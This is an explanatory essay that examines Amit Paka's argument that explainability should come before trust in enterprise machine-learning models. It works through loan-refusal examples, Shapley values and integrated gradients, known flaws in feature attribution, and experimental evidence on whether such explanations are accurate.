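# Amit Paka's argument that explainability is a precondition for trustworthy enterprise AI

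## What Amit Paka argues

Many companies now leave routine decisions to machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their rules from past examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Banks use them to score loan applicants, and shops use them to recommend products. Explainability is the ability to say why a model gave a particular output, in terms a person can use. Amit Paka, a technology entrepreneur, has argued since 2019 that a business needs this ability before the business, its customers or its regulators can trust what its models do.

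Paka is a founder and the chief operating officer of Fiddler AI, which sells software for explaining, monitoring and governing AI systems. He previously led product teams at Microsoft, Samsung and PayPal and founded companies that Samsung and PayPal bought, according to AI Accelerator Institute's *The control plane for autonomous AI* (2026), the notice for one of his talks. He started Fiddler in 2018 with Krishna Gade, who had led the Facebook team behind the "Why am I seeing this post?" feature, according to NVIDIA's *AI Explains AI*. By January 2026 the company had raised $100 million. Paka therefore sells the tools that his argument recommends, and he has made much of his case on the company's blog or in interviews that the company sponsored. Those texts are good evidence of what he thinks but poor evidence that he is right.

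### The Samsung campaign

Paka traces the idea to his time running Samsung's shopping apps. On the MLOps Coffee Sessions podcast, in the June 2021 episode *Model Performance Monitoring and Why You Need it Yesterday*, he recalled testing whether Samsung's customers would buy its products by talking to a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. The test came with a million-dollar advertising campaign, and a machine-learning model picked 300,000 people from a database of 21 million as the audience. As product manager, Paka wanted to know why the model had picked those people, and whether the campaign had targeted the wrong ones or something else was wrong. He could not tell, and he blamed the model's opacity. Gade had faced a similar problem at Facebook, where the company struggled to rebut suspicions of bias in the news feed after the US elections because the feed was produced by a complex combination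 of models.

Paka would have learned something useful from an explanation, for example that the model favoured people who had just bought a phone. But to find out whether they were the wrong audience, he needed a comparison, such as showing the same advertisements to a second group chosen at random. Samsung's data team was poorly equipped to run one. By Paka's account, it compared two models by running one for a week and the other the week after, which mixes up any difference between the models with any difference between the weeks. Paka had good reason to want explanations, but a better experiment would have answered much of his question without them.

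### One refused loan

Paka uses loans as his example most often, and one refusal can introduce the vocabulary. Suppose a bank refuses a $10,000 loan to a woman who earns $55,000 a year, owes $18,000, and missed a card payment last spring.

If the bank uses a scorecard, the reason is easy to find. Every applicant starts at 500 points, gains 40 for an income above $50,000, loses 30 for debts above $15,000 and loses 50 for a missed payment in the past year. She ends on 460, and the bank lends from 480 upwards. Anyone with a pencil can check this. A scorecard of this sort is an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow directly. (Even here "the" reason is slippery: with the payment made she would have had 510 points, and with smaller debts 490, so either change would have got her the loan.)

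Now suppose the bank uses several hundred decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions, which together put her chance of default at 31 percent. The bank refuses anyone above 25 percent. How much the missed payment counts against her depends on her income, her debts and forty other things. The model is a black-box model because the bank can inspect every number in it and still be unable to trace how her application led to the refusal.

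To give her a reason, the bank has to run a second method on the finished model. The method might change her inputs, measure how the 31 percent moves, and identify the missed payment as the input that raised it most. This is called a post-hoc explanation because the bank computes it after training instead of reading it directly off the model. Fiddler's product generates these explanations using attribution methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

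A local explanation covers a single decision, such as one applicant's loan refusal, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all its data. The two can differ. Income may matter most across a million applicants, for example, even if this applicant was refused because of a missed payment. In Fiddler AI's *AI in Banking* (November 2020), Paka added a middle level that explains groups of cases. His examples in SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs opens AI ‘black box’ to solve bias problem* (2021), an interview that Fiddler sponsored, were why a model rates loans in California, or loans to men, as high-risk.

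### The argument in four steps

Paka makes his case in pieces, over several years of posts and interviews. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Models learn relationships that people did not design and cannot see. Paka wrote this in July 2021 in a post for Fiddler AI, *EU Mandates Explainability and Monitoring in Proposed GDPR of AI*. Algorithms train the model on data automatically, he argued, and the model can absorb interactions among its inputs that people could not otherwise discern.
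2. Behaviour that nobody sees can hide bias, errors and decay. In the same post he warned that a model can pick up or amplify bias in its training data, and that its performance can fall when the data coming in change.
3. Customers, managers and regulators need reasons for particular decisions. Paka argued this for customers and regulators in Fiddler AI's *Regulations to Trust AI Are Here. And it's a Good Thing* (September 2019), which Forbes ran first. For a bank's own staff he made the point in the 2020 banking post, where he listed the questions they must be able to answer, among them which features led to one applicant's approval or rejection.
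4. So explanation must come before trust. His bluntest wording is in Fiddler AI's *Introducing All-Purpose Explainable AI* (April 2021): "MLOps is therefore incomplete without model explainability." MLOps is the trade's name for the work of deploying and running models.

Paka's claim about what models learn appeared earlier in a speech by Lael Brainard, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. His *Supporting Responsible Use of AI in Financial Services* (January 2021) summarised the speech and credited her with the same two reasons, in nearly the same words. The contrast he took from her, between statistical models that people design and machine-learning models that algorithms train, is a little too sharp. A logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, also uses an algorithm to learn its weights from data. People choose its form, a weighted sum, which makes it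 readable. The several hundred trees are opaque because they contain so many interactions.

Paka gives examples of hidden problems in models. In one, a company trains a hiring model mostly on employed candidates, and the model gets worse when a recession leaves most applicants unemployed. In another, a lender leaves race out of its model, but other inputs correlated with race serve as proxies for it. Both dangers are real, but a company can detect them without explaining any individual decision, by counting approvals for each racial group and comparing predictions with later outcomes. Explanations are more useful when outcomes take years to arrive, as with a loan that may default in 2030, or when approvals differ between groups and nobody knows which inputs cause the difference.

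The better argument for explaining individual decisions is that people need reasons in particular cases. The woman the bank refused cannot learn why from a table of approval rates. But her need for a reason does not by itself show that trust requires explanation. The bank may owe her a reason whether or not anybody trusts its model, and hearing it may make her trust the model less. To conclude that explanation must come before trust, Paka also needs the claim that good results cannot justify trust by themselves, which Paka mostly takes for granted. Yet passengers trust a lift because an inspector has passed it, though few of them could say how the brakes work.

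### Different people, different explanations

Paka argues that different people need different explanations of a model. In his July 2021 post for Fiddler AI, he wrote that a model's developer needs a great deal of detail and a compliance officer much less, while the explanation for a person affected by the model's output should be simple and suggest what to do next. On the podcast, he added managers who want to know how the model is working for the business, and staff who take calls from puzzled customers.

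For the refused loan, the developer might want the contribution of all forty-odd inputs, to check whether any is affecting the decision in a way it shouldn't. The compliance officer might want the few that mattered most, and some assurance that none is a proxy for race or sex. Paka argues that the woman herself should learn how the bank reached its decision and what would improve her chances. Even if the missed payment counted most against her, she can't undo it, but she can pay down her debts. A sentence such as "with debts below $12,000 you would have qualified" is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change for the decision to change. She needs both the main reason and this advice to understand why she was refused and what she can do about it.

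Paka also treats understanding a model as a design problem. In Fiddler AI's *How to Design to make AI Explainable* (January 2020), he described the company's screen for a high-risk loan to which a model had given a probability of 0.264. A bar for each input shows how far it pushed the prediction up or down, and filters pick out the largest effects. The user can change an input with a slider and see a new prediction and explanation. Each explanation takes 150,000 runs of the model, which the software finishes in about a second or less. Paka wrote that trying out changes this way helps users understand the model and build trust in its mechanics. He mentioned that an alternative chart had tested as less intuitive, but he reported no test of whether the screen helped people judge loans better, and a pleasant screen could raise trust in a bad model as easily as in a good one.

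### Adding monitoring

An explanation describes a model as it is when the explanation is produced. Looking back in Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Series C* (January 2026), Gade and Paka wrote that a system explainable on Monday can behave differently by Friday, because the data drift or somebody retrains the model. This is why they took an interest in model monitoring, which means tracking a deployed model's inputs, outputs and errors to catch changes in its behaviour. By 2021, Paka was telling podcast listeners that customers had begun to ask for explainability and monitoring together.

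Fiddler calls the combination Model Performance Management. Gade set out the framework in Fiddler AI's *Introducing ML Model Performance Management*, and Paka explained it on the podcast. A bank that followed it would first check the training data for missing values and for groups with too few examples. After training the model, the bank would find out which inputs the model relies on and for which applicants it performs worst. At launch, the bank would compare the current model, the "champion", with one or more challengers. It would then monitor live decisions, especially for the groups it had checked before launch, and use what it found in the next round of training. Paka said the typical data scientist did none of this.

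He borrowed the underlying idea from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a system at a desired state. If a driver wants to go 25 miles per hour and a sensor reads 27, the controller slows the car to 25. For a lending model, the desired state might be a limit on the difference in treatment between men and women. When the difference in live decisions exceeds that limit, the bank retrains the model on data that reflect the new conditions.

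The analogy suits monitoring better than explanation. A speed sensor measures speed without explaining it, and cruise control can hold a car at 25 without anyone knowing that the road has begun to slope. A car going too fast needs only one correction, but a lending model that has begun to disfavour women could be doing so for many reasons, from a broken data feed to a change in who applies. Paka said on the podcast, according to the show notes on Metacast, that when a model runs into trouble, the team has to find the root cause. Here explanation is a tool for diagnosis, a role that is more modest than serving as the basis for trust and easier to defend.

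### How strong is the claim?

"Explanation before trust" has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that nobody should trust a model whose individual decisions nobody can explain, however well it performs. The weak reading is that explanation, along with testing and monitoring, helps people judge how far to trust a model. If a black-box model had predicted defaults accurately for five years and passed every fairness check, someone who holds the strong reading would still not trust it, while someone who holds the weak reading probably would, but would also welcome explanations.

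Paka's sentence about MLOps being incomplete sounds strong, though he wrote it to launch a product. His warning in July 2021 that practitioners cannot ensure a model is fair without a good understanding of its behaviour also sounds strong. Elsewhere he is milder. In 2019 he expected rules on transparency to "help increase trust". In the July 2021 post he calls explanations "a critical tool in achieving trust with AI", which leaves room for other tools. In another Forbes article, which Fiddler AI's *Responsible AI With Model Risk Management* (2020) summarises, he recommended explainability as a good fit for model risk management, banks' procedures for validating, approving and watching the models they use. In the January 2021 article on the Federal Reserve speech, he accepted that a secondary model, which a bank runs only to check its main one, needs less transparency. He also granted there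 that post-hoc explanations can be unreliable and that even an accurate one does not guarantee a fair model.

Paka's account of who buys also suggests that the need for explainability depends on the stakes, which is hard to reconcile with a universal precondition. He said on the podcast that the urgent demand comes from firms that cannot operate without satisfying a regulator. Other firms want to avoid embarrassment, and oil and gas companies, where a single decision can be worth $10 million to $20 million, want to protect their return. His words support the weak reading for models in general, and something close to the strong one for high-stakes decisions about people, such as loans and hiring.

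By 2026 his subject had changed to AI agents, programs that use a language model and other software to carry out tasks in many steps. In Fiddler AI's *OpenClaw and the Observability Gap in Autonomous AI Assistants* (February 2026), about an open-source assistant that works through messaging apps, Paka wrote that operators must see what an agent did at every step, with enough context to understand why. He called running one without that visibility "closer to faith than engineering". This is as strong as anything he wrote about loans, but he now asks mainly for a record of steps. Such a record can show that an agent fetched the woman's credit file, ran the scoring model and sent the refusal letter, but not why the model scored her as it did. Gade and Paka conceded in the January 2026 post for Fiddler AI that tracing shows an operator only what happened. They had also concluded that "visibility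 is not the same thing as control", and they now wanted software that blocks forbidden actions while the agent is running. The abstract of Paka's April 2026 talk, on the AI Accelerator Institute page, mentions monitoring, auditable governance and enforced policy, but not explanation.

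## How Shapley values and integrated gradients explain one prediction

Feature attribution divides one prediction among a model's inputs. This is easy in a scorecard, where each input affects the score separately, but in a black-box model the inputs interact. If low income lowers the score mostly for people who are also in debt, the model doesn't determine how much of the drop is due to income, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing it.

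### Dividing one applicant's risk

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule for splitting what partners earn together. If the partners join one at a time, each partner's share is the amount the total changes when they join, averaged over every order in which the partners could have joined.

In a model, the inputs take the place of the partners. Suppose an invented model puts the risk of default at 0.10 for an applicant with neither low income nor high debt, 0.20 for low income alone, 0.25 for high debt alone and 0.55 for both. An applicant has both problems. Start from somebody with neither and add the problems in each order:

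| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Debt, then income | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Low income adds three times as much risk for an applicant with debt as for one without it. On average, low income adds 0.20 and debt adds 0.25, which together make up the 0.45 difference between this applicant's risk and that of an applicant with neither problem.

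For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any subset that excludes *i*, and *v*(*S*) is how much the prediction changes when only the inputs in *S* take the applicant's values. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

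Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies these four axioms. An input that never changes the result receives nothing (dummy). Two inputs that add the same amount to every group receive equal shares (symmetry). The shares add up to the whole difference (efficiency). If a bank adds two models together, each input's share in the combined model is the sum of its shares in the two (linearity). Linearity is the hardest to justify as a requirement of fairness. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient".

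*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, the best-known version of Shapley values for machine learning. Calculating Shapley values requires predictions with some inputs left out, but a model that expects forty inputs will not run on thirty-nine. SHAP fills in the missing inputs with values from other people's records and averages the resulting predictions.

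### Compared with whom?

The explanation depends on the baseline, which is the reference case or group that supplies those values. If we compare the same applicant with people who also have high debt but earn enough, her risk is 0.30 higher than their 0.25. The explanation attributes all of that difference to income and none to debt, because her debt is the same as theirs.

Both answers are correct. One explains why she is riskier than an applicant with no problems, and the other why she is riskier than other people in debt. So two banks could run the same model with the same software, and one could tell her that debt was the main reason while the other tells her that debt played no part.

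In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019), researchers at Fiddler, trained a model on data from Lending Club, an online lender, and picked a high-income borrower whom it would reject, with a score of 0.28. When they compared her with all applicants, her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00, and most of the difference in score was attributed to the number of accounts she had recently opened. When they compared her only with accepted applicants, those three inputs received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, which made them minor reasons for the rejection. Merrick and Taly considered the second comparison more appropriate, and concluded that whoever wants the explanation should choose the baseline deliberately.

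The choice of baseline can also hide a feature's influence. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest giving a refused applicant a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as her age, so that the whole attribution falls on things she can change. This is sensible when the aim is to advise her, but it is dangerous in an audit because age would receive exactly zero attribution however heavily the model relied on it.

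The scores also depend on how the software fills the gaps. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals firm whose model recommends every man and no woman, in a population where all the good lifters are men. SHAP's original definition fills the gaps only from people who share the applicant's known values. When the known value is that the applicant lifts well, those people are all men, so sex and lifting receive 0.05 each even though the model ignores lifting. KernelSHAP, the common sampling version, fills the gaps from everybody and gives sex 0.10 and lifting nothing.

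Kumar and colleagues call the choice between filling from everybody and matching the known values a catch-22. Filling from everybody creates applicants who could not exist, such as a person with no debts and a high debt-to-income ratio, and the attribution then depends on how the model happens to score them. Matching the known values avoids this problem but credits inputs that the model never uses. On a set of diabetes records, Sundararajan and Najmi found that matching gave non-zero shares to seven inputs that their model ignored. That is a fault if the bank wants to know how its model works, but it may help if the bank is looking for proxies for race.

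Shapley's rule gives a unique answer only after someone chooses a baseline and a way to fill in missing features, and the axioms don't determine either choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and reached much the same view as Merrick and Taly had seven years earlier. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes an attribution also states the assumptions behind it.

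### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, devised a different rule for neural networks. (Taly later moved to Fiddler.) Integrated gradients changes all the inputs together, in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, and adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along the way:

$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

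The applicant's values are *x*, the baseline's are *x'*, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. The derivative measures how fast the prediction *f* changes as input *i* changes.

To apply integrated gradients to the loan, let *a* measure how low her income is and *b* how high her debt is, each from 0 to 1, and let the risk be 0.10 + 0.10*a* + 0.15*b* + 0.20*ab*. This reproduces the four risks above. Along the straight line, the sensitivity to income is 0.10 + 0.20α, which averages 0.20, and the sensitivity to debt averages 0.25. These averages match the Shapley values because the formula is so simple. For the cube of the sum of two inputs, with values 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi give 180 and 36 by integrated gradients but 170 and 46 by Shapley values, and both pairs add up to 216.

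Integrated gradients needs a differentiable model, meaning one whose output has a slope wherever the method has to measure it. Decision trees don't meet this requirement. As debt rises, a tree's prediction stays flat until debt passes a cut-off and then jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. A bank that scores applicants with several hundred trees therefore has to use another method, such as Shapley values.

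Neural networks have the slopes that integrated gradients needs, and in April 2021 Paka announced in a post for Fiddler AI that the company would use the method to explain deep models with mixed inputs. His example was a lending model that takes both structured data and text, and he also mentioned customers whose inputs include whole tables and sequences of event records. He did not explain why the method suits these models, but the reason is computational. Treating every word of a text as a partner in Shapley's game would take an enormous number of model runs, whereas one gradient calculation gives the sensitivity to every input at once. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the inventors of integrated gradients found that 20 to 300 steps along the line bring the total within 5 percent. Because the shares add up, the software can sum them over the words to get the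 share of the whole text, which fits Paka's promise of explanations "at any granularity".

Integrated gradients still needs a neutral baseline, and a neutral applicant is harder to imagine than a black image or an empty page. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the method's original uniqueness claims, and they prove four sounder versions.

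### The cost of an explanation, and Fiddler's screen

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the formula covers every group of inputs. Two inputs form four groups, counting the empty one, and forty form about 1.1 trillion. At 150,000 model runs a second, roughly the speed Paka reported for Fiddler, one exact explanation of a forty-input prediction against a single baseline case would take about twelve weeks.

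Software therefore estimates Shapley values by sampling. It draws an ordering of the inputs at random, switches them one by one from the baseline's values to the applicant's, records how far each switch moves the prediction, and averages each input's effect over many orderings. With forty inputs, each ordering takes 41 runs, so 150,000 runs cover about 3,600 orderings. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) describes KernelSHAP, which instead samples groups of inputs and fits the shares by regression. Some kinds of model allow faster methods. Tree ensembles have had a fast algorithm for years, and *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) offers one for product-kernel methods. It computes exact values in about two seconds, while sampling took about thirty seconds to approximate them.

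Sampling error can be large enough to hide whether an input raised or lowered a prediction. When Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour by comparing it with 100 randomly chosen cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15. With the whole test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. But that small average was misleading, because the hour had the largest effect of any input in over 60 percent of the comparisons with individual cases, raising the forecast in some and lowering it in others. More computation would not fix this, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes other cases in which even exact SHAP scores mislead.

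The loan screen that Paka described for Fiddler AI in January 2020 depends on all this, and each explanation takes 150,000 model runs. The screen shows the Shapley values as a tornado plot, with horizontal bars stacked on either side of a centre line. The position of each slider shows where the applicant's value falls in the whole dataset.

Paka's walkthrough never mentions the baseline. A loan officer who sees a long bar beside "debt" learns that debt raised the applicant's score, but she also needs to know whom the applicant is being compared with, and few officers would think to ask.

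The bars and the sliders also measure different things. In the invented loan example, the bar for debt would show 0.25, but moving the slider from high debt to low reduces the risk by 0.35, from 0.55 to 0.20. The bar averages the effect of debt over both orderings, while the slider shows its effect for this applicant, whose income is low. Putting the two side by side on the screen encourages an officer to misread the bar as a forecast of what the slider will do.

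### From one applicant to a gap between groups

FairCanary extends attribution from one person's prediction to the predictions for two groups. In August 2022, in Fiddler's *FairCanary*, Paka presented it as a way to monitor a live model for unfairness and find the inputs responsible. The method comes from *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2021). Two of the three worked at Fiddler for most of the project.

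The software sorts each group's scores into bins of equal size and compares the averages bin by bin, for example the top tenth of men with the top tenth of women. To find debt's part in the gap, it subtracts debt's average attribution among the men in the bin from its average among the women. If the average is 0.09 for the women and 0.05 for the men, debt accounts for 0.04 of the gap. The features' parts always add up to the whole gap, because each person's attributions sum to her score minus the baseline's, and the baseline cancels out as long as both groups share it. The calculation also takes little compute, since it reuses attributions that the monitoring software has already computed for each prediction.

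Ghosh and colleagues tested the attribution method on a simulated model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 invented job seekers a day. On the second day they added a fault that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. A gap of thousands of dollars opened between the predicted salaries of men and women, and the method correctly attributed most of it to education. But the salary formula was a weighted sum with no interactions, the kind of model on which attribution is least likely to go wrong. The test shows that the method can divide up a gap correctly, but it is little evidence that the method works on a black-box model or that changing the input with the largest share would close the gap.

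### Overlapping inputs

Banks' inputs often repeat one another, which can distort attributions. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of an existing input can change every share even though the predictions stay the same. Suppose the loan file records debt as both a total and a monthly payment, and each can be calculated from the other. Suppose also that the software fills gaps by matching known values, and that the four risks in the loan example are the resulting averages. Income's share then rises from 0.20 to 0.23, while the two debt columns receive 0.11 each, or 0.22 together, down from 0.25 for the single column. The duplicate column has made income the main reason. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes giving shares to groups of related inputs instead, which would help here if the bank knows which inputs belong together.

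In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof of a related limit. When inputs are correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once be faithful to the individual model, stay the same when the bank retrains that model from a different random start, and put every input in order. In their credit example, retraining the same model on the same data can make income the top input about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half.

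This theorem concerns global rankings, and each ranking may be accurate for its own model. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over 25 or more models, which makes the ranking stable by reporting ties. This is less helpful to a refused applicant, because the lender used one model to refuse her and the average does not describe that particular model.

### Causes and advice

The axioms behind Shapley values and integrated gradients have nothing to do with causes in the world. Debt may predict default because it strains a household, or because people borrow after losing their jobs. The attribution would be the same in both cases, but paying off the debt would make a borrower safer only in the first.

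Causal versions of the Shapley value replace the average prediction for people who happen to have a given debt with the prediction to expect if somebody set the debt to that amount (*Null importance*, 2026). This requires knowing what causes what, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the necessary models or assumptions often do not fit fast production systems. An attribution can suggest where to look for a cause but cannot establish one, yet Fiddler's current product page, *Explainable AI with AI Observability*, offers local explanations that "uncover the root cause of an individual issue".

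Attribution also fails to show which change would alter the model's decision. Kumar and colleagues give a model with one input and the formula 2 − (*x* − 1)², where a higher score is better. A person at *x* = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so her input receives a share of +2. Any change to *x* would lower her score, because 2 is the maximum, but the positive share might lead her to conclude that increasing *x* would help.

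*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises such examples to every method whose shares add up to the whole difference and that treats separate effects separately, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For any share such a method can report, and any way a model can behave near the applicant, the paper constructs a model that has both. If a bank's models can be as flexible as an ordinary neural network, nobody can guarantee that using the shares to judge whether an input should go up or down will beat guessing.

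A feature's share of a prediction does not show whether a small change in that feature would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose an applicant differs from the baseline only in debt, owing 18,000 dollars instead of 5,000. In one model, risk rises steadily with debt. In another, it rises faster, peaks at 15,000 dollars and then falls slightly. Both models give the same risk at 5,000 dollars and the same risk at 18,000, so debt receives the same share in both, because its share must equal the whole difference in risk. But repaying 1,000 dollars would lower her risk in the first model and raise it in the second. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also finds the requirement that shares add up to the whole difference too restrictive, and builds a method without it.

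This worst-case result does not show that attributions always mislead. They give the right direction when the model is a weighted sum, and real models may be less extreme than the ones in the proof. Only experiments can show how often the methods go wrong on trained models.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest testing the model directly as a remedy. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot jump, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5 percent change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1 percent. The check would raise no false alarms and catch over 90 percent of real effects. Fiddler's screen already used more than seven times as many runs for each set of bars.

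A bank often needs far fewer runs of the model. Suppose it lends to applicants whose risk is below 0.22. If the woman with both problems had a better income, her risk would still be 0.25, and the bank would refuse her again. If she paid down her debts instead, her risk would be 0.20 and she would get the loan. Nobody could work that out from shares of 0.20 and 0.25, but two runs of the model, or two movements of Paka's sliders, would show it.

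## Experiments on whether explanations are accurate and useful

In a September 2019 article for Fiddler AI, Paka wrote that integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME made it "feasible" for companies to comply with new rules on automated decisions. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) varies an applicant's inputs, records the black-box model's predictions and fits a weighted sum to them. The weights serve as the explanation. In an August 2024 post for Fiddler, however, Paka and Karen He called the explainability of large language models "still an unsolved research problem".

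In January 2021, Paka acknowledged that post-hoc explanations can be unreliable and that even an accurate one does not guarantee a fair model. Both cautions came from the Federal Reserve speech he was summarising, and he softened them. Brainard (2021), in *Supporting Responsible Use of AI and Equitable Outcomes in Financial Services*, said that post-hoc explanations "may not always be accurate or reliable", but Paka left out "accurate". She warned banks against relying fully on models that nobody has tested over time, while he wrote only that a fair model takes time and experience. She said explanations "can be an important tool" for giving bank managers confidence, and he called them "a critical tool". He also described interpretable models as "potentially less accurate", which she had not said. Any short summary loses some caution, but most of these changes favour a company that sells explanations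 of black-box models.

### Explaining 3,000 refusals

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with researchers at Stanford's business school on the most direct test of Paka's 2019 claim. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave seven companies, including Fiddler, the same credit models and asked them to explain what the models did. The researchers did not disclose which results belonged to which company, so outsiders cannot tell how well Fiddler's tool performed. One company, also unnamed, skipped the part on refusals.

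The team sampled just over 600,000 people who had applied for a new credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Using credit report data from before these people applied, it trained four models to predict serious default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs. A larger neural network and XGBoost, a popular program for building ensembles of decision trees, used all 652. The team then took 3,000 applicants whose risk XGBoost put above 10 percent, treated them as refused, and used each tool to identify the four inputs that best explained each refusal. Lenders in the United States typically give refused applicants up to four reasons.

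Nobody knew the right answers, so Blattner and colleagues devised two indirect tests. The first looks for another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model would accept this look-alike, something other than those four inputs must have mattered. The second test improves the four inputs and measures how far the predicted risk falls. For the two complex models, the average results were:

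| How the tool chose four inputs | Look-alikes accepted | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants who then qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

SHAP did well on both tests, while LIME did little better than chance. LIME came closer to SHAP on the logistic regression, probably because LIME approximates a model with a weighted sum and logistic regression is built on one. So Paka's 2019 sentence grouped methods of very different quality. None of the tools explained the refusals with integrated gradients, so the tests don't establish how good that method is.

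Small choices also affected the results. Some tools ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign. With one of these tools, the model accepted 24 percent of the look-alikes. A large negative value marks an input that lowered the applicant's risk, so it cannot be a reason for refusing her. One of the companies selling explanation software made this elementary mistake.

The look-alike test can pass a tool that names an input the model ignores, if that input rises and falls with one the model uses. Look-alikes will tend to share both inputs, so the model will refuse them. The second test guards against this, because changing an ignored input doesn't change the prediction. Changing the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values always lowered the predicted risk by more than changing their closest correlates did, which makes it much more likely that SHAP had found inputs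 the complex models were using.

### When two methods disagree

Even good tools produced different results. When two tools both used the largest positive SHAP values on a complex model, their lists of four inputs had on average only 1.8 in common, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Some of this difference is harmless, because a complex model may have separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools may list different ones. But after Blattner and colleagues grouped the inputs into 14 families, such as loan balance and credit limit, the overlap for complex models rose only to about 2.3 out of four.

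Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients. For a neural network trained on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs each, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods sometimes disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 inputs each. They disagreed still more on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

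Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) point out that different methods often measure different things, and reject the idea that each prediction has one true explanation. For example, a gradient and a Shapley value can have opposite signs and both be right. This defence works only if the person reading the explanation knows what the method measures.

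Many practitioners seem to lack a reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one explanation better matched their intuition. In nearly a quarter, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, though the credit study found a wide gap between the two on such data. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no clear way to resolve them. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose pairs that disagreed strongly.

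Choosing the more intuitive explanation is a particular problem for Paka's argument. One data scientist described two explanations of a refused loan, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal and one in which it counted against refusal. The data scientist would trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. But the second might be accurate, and the model might have learned something absurd. A bank that keeps whichever explanation looks sensible would then discard the evidence that its model is wrong.

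### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that banks and courts should use models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a post-hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell who those people are.

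This argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which build a simple stand-in for the model, and weaker against Shapley values, which don't. A correctly computed Shapley value is a true statement about an average, though it leaves out the variation behind it, just as a town's average income doesn't show who is poor. Rudin's separate complaint about omission does apply to Shapley values, because a correct explanation can still give too little detail about how the model uses an input for anyone to find the fault in the model.

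Rudin also shows how an explanation can match every prediction and still give the wrong reason. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American data, so a simple model that predicts rearrest from race might closely imitate a black box that uses only age and criminal history. A defendant would then be told, wrongly, that the computer rated him dangerous because he is black. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending.

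Her alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that uses only a defendant's age and number of past crimes. She reports that it predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Using fewer inputs also reduces the chance of a clerical error. If each entry has an independent 1 percent chance of being mistyped, about 73 percent of COMPAS files will contain at least one error.

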